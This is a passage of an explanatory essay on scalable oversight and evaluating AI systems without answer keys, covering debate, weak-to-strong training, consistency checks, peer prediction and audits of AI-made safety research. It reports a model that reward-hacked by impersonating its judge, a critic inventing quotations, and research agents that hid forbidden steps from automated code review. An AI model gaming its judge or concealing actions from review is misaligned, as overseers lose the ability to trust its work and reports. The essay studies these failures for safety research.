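Kenton and Siegel's team tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. AI judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine. On the three sets where an article was hidden from the judge, judges with debate were also more accurate than judges who answered without help, but not more accurate than judges who read the article. On the other sets, where nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

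The researchers also let models choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, judges were just as likely to believe a model that had chosen the wrong answer as one that had chosen the right one. They were much better at rejecting a wrong choice when a second model argued against it. In training, a judge who believes whatever the model argues would reward the model's existing mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues suspected that AI judges did poorly partly because they had little practice at judging debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and judges chose an answer before and after reading the arguments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but fell slightly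 with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of them would have improved by guessing again. They finished only about nine points ahead of the consultancy group. Judging by the percentages, one group had about 92 people and the other about 80, and chance could easily produce a nine-point difference between groups that small. These participants also mostly lacked facts, which a debater can supply, so the test was more like the ones with hidden stories than it first appears.

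The AI judges usually answered correctly without debate, and debate had mixed effects on their accuracy. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which was not a statistically significant drop, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Letting AI judges discuss the debate did not reliably help. When Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different starting beliefs and had panels of three reach a consensus, the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Copies of one model may make the same mistakes.

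*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers the most useful explanation of these mixed results. Its experiments used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model acted as critic by saying whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison without a critic, the first model defended its own solution, so it did not have to argue for an answer it thought was wrong.

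The researchers tested five pairs of debater and judge models. They scored judges by averaging the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge that approved everything would score badly. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. In those three pairs, judges approved fewer incorrect solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as they did without a critic.

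Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from one unsuccessful pair, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the successful pairs also contained the most capable models. But a developer could check both conditions, at least on problems with known solutions, before relying on debate.

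Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A weak judge may do better if the models don't compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this format raised the weakest judges' accuracy by an average of 6.3 points but lowered the accuracy of two stronger groups by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

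### Training models to win debates

A single debate can't show what happens when a model has practiced against the same judge thousands of times. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the rewards come from an AI judge's verdicts. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure what the model had learned.

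In the ordinary version, the judge assessed each solution eight times, and the model's reward was the share of favorable verdicts. The model's rewards kept rising, but after a while its solutions got worse. It had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Researchers call this reward hacking because the model earns rewards without doing the task well.

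In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which was rewarded whenever the judge ruled against the solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model mostly kept the accuracy it had gained. At its best, the model solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% in the ordinary version and 77.3% when rewarded directly for correct answers. The stability may matter more than the modest two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

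The critic could also exploit the judge's bias toward long texts. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem, but that may be too short to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think models trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless a restriction like this prevents it.

When they made the judge much weaker, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the first model reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge. Elasky and his coauthors found no such benefit from replies, but they tested models that had not been trained against the judge.

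It is less clear whether the critic needs to keep improving. The research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On 28 questions in programming, logic and formal mathematics, adding a critic reduced reward hacking in the two areas where it had occurred. Selecting the most effective critiques did not measurably change the solutions' accuracy, although a test with so few questions could have missed a small benefit. In the mathematics study, by contrast, a fixed critic was no better than having no critic.

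### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

A different approach is to test whether a stronger model can learn to answer correctly even when its supervisor makes mistakes. Burns and co-authors introduced this idea, called weak-to-strong generalization, in 2023. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor. It labels a set of questions, getting some wrong, and the researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They then test the stronger model against an answer key.

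Suppose the weak model is right 70% of the time, and the strong model would be right 90% of the time if it learned from correct labels. If the strong model reaches 80% after learning from the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the 20-point gap. Researchers call this fraction the performance gap recovered. Debate training in the mathematics study recovered 45% by a similar measure that used the ordinary AI-judged version as its starting point.

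A strong model can do better than the weak model that labels its training data because it may already have the relevant knowledge and only need the labels to identify the task. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this explanation mathematically. If the weak model's mistakes are random, the strong model can't predict them and may learn the correct rule instead. But if the weak model always approves long answers, the strong model can learn to do the same. This is a serious concern for human supervisors, whose mistakes are often systematic.

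Researchers now understand better when the method works, but they have no general guarantee that it will. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, a strong model can outperform its weak teacher but can also harmfully overfit the teacher's labels. When labels are plentiful, stopping training early is crucial, but it is hard to know when to stop without an answer key.

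*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a research project in which AI agents try to increase the performance gap recovered. The agents can do this because the correct answers are known in every experiment, unlike in the tasks for which people would eventually need the method.

### Experts who can only rule out an answer

Sometimes no expert knows the whole answer, but each knows part of it. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments.

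Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to one expert's field. For every question, the researchers pick an expert at random and ask whether the correct answer is in that expert's field. If the expert says yes, the researchers know the correct answer. If the expert says no, they have ruled out a random one of the *K* − 1 wrong answers.

Suppose there are four options and a model is wrong on 15% of questions. Its wrong answer will be the one the expert ruled out a third of the time, or on 5% of questions. We can work backward from that figure:

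accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × share of questions on which the model picks the ruled-out option.

If *K* = 4 and the model picks the ruled-out option 5% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85, or 85%. Yin and his coauthors write the formula using how often the model avoids that option, which gives the same result: 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85.

Ruling out an option provides less information than giving the answer, so in this example the method would need about 3.4 times as many questions to match the precision of ordinary labels. With 16 options and a model that is right only 22% of the time, it would need about 65 times as many. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two kinds of label when some correct answers are available.

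The random choice of expert is essential because experts who could choose which option to rule out might pick the most obviously wrong one. A model that never chose such options would then appear 100% accurate, however often it chose more plausible wrong ones.

The formula also magnifies experts' mistakes. Suppose 2% of the options that experts rule out are actually correct. A model that is right 85% of the time will then pick the ruled-out option on 6.6% of questions (0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 85%), and its estimated accuracy will fall to about 80%. The estimate could fall further if experts make most of their mistakes on the difficult questions that a better model gets right.

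The researchers tested the method on questions with known answers and generated the experts' replies from the answer key instead of asking real experts. On a medical licensing exam, the model's accuracy estimated from ruled-out options was 92.7%, the same as its accuracy on the full set of labels. This confirms that the arithmetic works when the replies are correct. It does not show whether a real cardiologist can reliably rule out heart disease in cases that no single doctor can diagnose, and those cases have no answer key.

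### From questions with answers to questions without them

All these experiments depend on the assumption that a method that works on questions with known answers will also work on questions without them. Debate has helped with tasks as different as reading stories and writing programs, which is some reason for optimism. But questions with known answers are the ones somebody has managed to answer, so they are not a random sample of all questions. Good results on such a sample can mislead, as they did with the heart models that failed on patients whom doctors had not tested.

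One reason the assumption might fail is that arguments about mathematics or code can end in something the judge can check, such as a calculation or a test case, while other arguments may not. If two models debate whether an experiment on mice is relevant to people, they may narrow the dispute to how similar mouse and human immune systems are, and experts may disagree about that too. The debate is still useful if the narrower question is easier to judge, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often it will be. A judge may also find it harder to tell a sound argument from one that is only persuasive when there is no definite answer to appeal to.

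Researchers also use answer keys to get their methods to work. The mathematics study could show that critiques of up to 150 words kept the judge accurate because the researchers knew which solutions were correct. Someone using debate to train a model to design experiments would have no answer key, so they would have to guess whether the same limit was suitable.

Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They point out that researchers can't directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task if they can't evaluate performance on it. Researchers would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to evaluate the task. Scalable oversight is supposed to provide that better evaluation, so its success on easier questions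 can't establish whether it works on these tasks.

They propose two kinds of test that would come closer to the real problem. Non-experts could use a method such as debate on fuzzy tasks that specialists can judge well, which would apply sandwiching to harder material. Or AI systems could work on research problems that people solved after the systems' training data ends, so the answers are known but the systems have not seen them. Developers would have good reason not to rely on debate if it failed these tests, but even if it passed, they would still have to assume that it works on questions no specialist can judge and no later result has settled. Those may include some questions in a safety assessment of a new AI system.

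## Judging whether an AI system is safe: oversight without an answer key

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). People then decide whether to trust the assessment and release the system. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could look convincing but be badly wrong, even if the agents have no wish to sabotage the research.

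### Why the assessment is hard to check

The most direct test would be to give the new system a chance to do serious harm, but that is too dangerous. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity, and must then judge what the results imply for the new system. The researchers who studied the hospital algorithm could check its proxy, cost, against blood tests and diagnoses, but safety researchers have no comparable record for checking theirs.

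Bowkis and colleagues contrast fuzzy tasks with crisp ones, such as proving a mathematical result, where experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define one precisely. But on other fuzzy tasks, even experts can share a mistaken view for a long time. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. The wait for that correction did little harm, but a company might release a dangerous AI system before anyone discovers an error in the safety assessment.

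People make such errors without any help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-made research may be harder to find:

- Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't make and a reviewer wouldn't look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
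- Agents often share training data and even weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so the same error may run through many of their studies.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have less time for each study and may overlook connections between studies.
- Research on very capable systems may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

Some experimental evidence already supports the first reason, since the mathematics model that learned to impersonate its judge was also exploiting a reviewer's weakness. The last reason is more speculative. The volume of research could also help, because agents can repeat one another's experiments with little effort, but a copy of the same model may repeat the same mistake.

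### How far ordinary science can go

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic about part of this work, because much of it consists of experiments that look like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. But a reader commented on the essay that progress in making AI more capable eventually shows up in revenue or chip production, while people have only their own fallible judgment to tell them whether a system is aligned with what they want.

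There is now good evidence that agents can do the experimental part. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, out of small models. The agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five public benchmarks for each fault. On all ten faults, models trained with the leading method also outscored the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

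Experienced human researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one each time. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the people could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The researchers who ran the study also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including cases where agents hid a forbidden step from the automated review of their code.

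Chen and colleagues chose these faults because they could test whether a method works with benchmarks rather than open-ended human judgment. The unseen benchmark is a good check that a method did more than train the model for the benchmarks the agents worked on. When the agents worked on only one benchmark for a fault, the improvement did not generalize. The unseen benchmark is still a proxy, and someone has to judge whether a small model's improved score is evidence about a far more capable system.

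### When five studies share one flaw

Suppose five studies all conclude that a new system is safe. If the system is dangerous, each study has a 10% chance of missing the danger. If the studies fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 0.001%. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the studies share a flaw that would make them all miss it, such as an honesty test that the system can recognize as a test. The chance that all five miss it is then at least 5%, which is 5,000 times as high. Another 50 studies with the same possible flaw would not bring it below 5%.

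A possible shared flaw can make a large difference to the final assessment. Suppose the assessors initially saw a 20% chance that the system was dangerous, a safe system would always pass, and each study had a 10% chance of missing the danger. After five favorable studies, the chance of danger is about 1 in 400,000 if the studies are independent, but about 1 in 80 with the possible shared flaw. The two cases are hard to tell apart by checking individual studies, because the 10% chance can be the same in both.

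Comparing studies in pairs may not be enough either. Suppose there are four equally likely possibilities: all three studies are wrong, only the first is, only the second is, or only the third is. Each study is then wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are also wrong a quarter of the time, when independence would imply an eighth.

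Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to the agents, to the biases of human reviewers and to assumptions common to a whole field. They consider these errors a problem for debate and similar methods, which break a question into parts that people can judge but have no satisfactory way to combine correlated probabilities. Relying on a few key studies would make the combination simpler, but the result would then depend on whoever chose the studies, which may be another agent.

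Using different models should help somewhat. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on exam questions from many subjects, a same-sized model from another family could detect a model's errors as well as a much stronger model could. On open-ended factual questions, a stronger checker did better. But models from different companies may have been trained on the same papers and learned the same mistaken belief about what an honesty test measures.

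### Answers that must fit together

Evaluators can find some errors without an answer key by asking a model several questions whose answers are logically linked. Suppose an AI assessor estimates an 8% chance that a new system will lie to users about its own mistakes, and a 5% chance that it will lie to users about anything. The second event includes the first, so it cannot be less likely, and at least one estimate must be wrong. If the assessor traded bets at these odds, a gambler could sell it a $1 bet on the first event for 8 cents, buy a $1 bet on the second from it for 5 cents, and make at least 3 cents whatever happened. Philosophers and economists call such a guaranteed profit a Dutch book.

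If the assessor had answered 1% and 2%, it would have passed, even if the true chance of each event was 40%.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested this approach on a chess program that plays better than any person. Rotating a board without pawns should not affect who is winning, but in rare cases rotating or mirroring a position changed the program's estimate of a player's chances by up to 69%. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an old language model, to make bail decisions for 1,560 defendants and for altered versions of each. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original defendant but granted it to one with a worse criminal record. The researchers could find these errors without knowing what any jailed defendant would have done.

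In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether more consistent models are also more accurate. They applied ten logical rules to forecasts of events whose outcomes they could look up. On questions from forecasting websites, models that broke a rule about conditional probabilities less often also had better Brier scores (a correlation of 0.92). Another rule says that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. On questions based on news articles, violations of this rule had a correlation of −0.36 with Brier scores, so the more consistent models were, if anything, less accurate.

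The overall relationship between consistency and accuracy probably exists partly because stronger models are better at both logic and forecasting, so making a given model more consistent may not make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy a rule, the forecasts broke that rule less often but did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent with other rules. A forecaster can also pass several of the consistency tests by answering 50% to every question.

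Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much guaranteed profit a gambler could make from 15 models' forecasts of stock returns. The guaranteed profit per dollar bet was about 100 times larger for the least consistent model than for the most consistent. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, although Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. In the one model tested with news headlines, adding a headline about the company made the forecasts less consistent, so giving an AI assessor a long file of evidence may also make its judgments less consistent. But Andrews and Sarkar also point out that a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

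People can be consistently wrong too. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people guessed the gender of bloggers from their writing. Their answers never contradicted one another but were right only 60% of the time. Similarly, a safety assessor that always believes the developer's account of a system might pass every logical test and still be wrong.

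### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction compares the answers of different reviewers instead of one reviewer's answers to different questions. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one reviewer is to give a certain answer, then sees another reviewer's answer and revises the estimate. The second reviewer's score is

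log(probability after seeing the answer) − log(probability before seeing it),

where the probability is that of the answer the first reviewer actually gave. A reviewer who helps the expert predict earns a positive score, and one who misleads it earns a negative score.

Suppose half of a large set of safety studies contain a serious flaw. Two careful reviewers each judge 80% of the studies correctly, and their mistakes are independent, so they agree on 68% of the studies (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Before seeing either answer, the expert puts the chance of "flawed" at 50%. After seeing one reviewer's answer, it puts the chance that the other's will match at 68%. With natural logarithms, a match scores 0.31 and a mismatch scores −0.45, for an average of about 0.07. A reviewer who flips a coin averages zero.

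Suppose both reviewers instead skip the reading and call a study flawed if it has no statistical appendix. Half the studies lack one, but this has nothing to do with their quality. Each reviewer's answer then predicts the other's perfectly, and the average score rises to 0.69, about ten times what they scored by reading the studies.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied this problem for students who grade one another's essays and could coordinate by grading on length or grammar. They proved that when graders have such an easy signal, no general method based only on their reports can guarantee that careful, honest grading earns the highest reward. They found it better to have a trusted grader check a few essays, reward students for agreeing with that grader, and give a fixed reward for the rest. The trusted grader may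 make random mistakes but must not be biased. For fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, there may be no such grader.

Peer prediction can still work well when models don't coordinate. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the model's lost accuracy, although the expert was about a sixtieth of the model's size. Asking a small model to judge the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge was much larger than the expert.

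The method did worse when deception was common. In one test with four participants, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once half the participants were deceptive, although a smaller expert resisted this better. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 across mathematical topics to only 0.02 in the humanities. Deciding what an honesty test implies about a future system may be more like a question in the humanities. Even in theory, the method only encourages models to report what they believe, and honest models that share a false belief will predict one another very well.

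### What safety reviewers could borrow

The earlier cases offer several ways to evaluate reviewers who make many decisions. A company releases too few major systems for statistics on its release decisions to mean much, but its reviewers may approve or reject hundreds of the studies used to make them.

A company could give reviewers AI assistance for a random half of these studies, as Dane County did with its risk score. It could then use the calculation from that trial to find out whether assistance reduces the total number of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, even if nobody learns which rejected studies were sound.

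This works only if flaws in approved studies are eventually found. If the assistance helps reviewers catch obvious flaws but persuades them to overlook subtle ones that nobody ever finds, it will look better than it is. Researchers have made similar comparisons in the debate experiments, but with an answer key. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, so a trial on real safety work might have to begin by introducing such a protocol.

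Researchers could use contraction, which relied on differences between lenient and strict judges in New York, to test whether an AI assessor picks the right studies to reject. They would need many reviewers, studies assigned to them in a way that is as good as random, and later evidence about every approved study, perhaps from replications. Bowkis and colleagues do not propose this design. It would suit reviews of routine experiments much better than a final assessment, which a single committee may decide.

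Seeded errors are much easier to use, and researchers have tried them on AI reviewers of scientific papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine learning papers. Skepthical found 71% of the astrophysics errors and 77% of the machine learning errors, while a version of GPT-5.5 with structured instructions found 61% and 81%. Two open-weight reviewers built for machine learning papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

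Such a test quickly exposes a useless reviewer, but it gives a less certain estimate of how many real errors a good one misses. Suppose reviewers find 75% of the planted errors and also 30 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were 40, and the reviewers missed ten. If the reviewers catch only 30% of real errors, there were 100, and they missed 70. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-made research to be unusually hard to spot, so an estimate of ten would probably be too low. They suggest having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a body of research while another team, with its own AI assistance, tries to find them. Researchers can also test reviewers on real mistakes. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) lists a collection of 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors later acknowledged, although it includes only errors that somebody found.

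Reviewers could also report bounds. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) used them to build alarms for AI judges and tried the idea on a benchmark in which judges compare chatbot answers. Suppose one AI reviewer calls 20 of 100 studies flawed and another calls 60 flawed. They must disagree on at least 40, so at least one of them is wrong on 20 or more. A company that requires 85% accuracy would know that at least one of its reviewers falls short, but not which. If the two reviewers agreed on every study, the alarm would not go off, even if both were always wrong.

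Bounds would be useful for the five safety studies too. If each has a 10% chance of missing a danger and nobody knows how their errors are related, the chance that all five miss it is between 0 and 10%. With the same starting estimate of 20%, the chance that the system is dangerous after all five find no danger could be as high as about 1 in 40. More studies of the same quality would not lower that limit, but a single study with only a 1% chance of missing the danger would lower it to about 1 in 400. The assessors would still have to justify the 1%, which is a judgment about how well a proxy measures safety.
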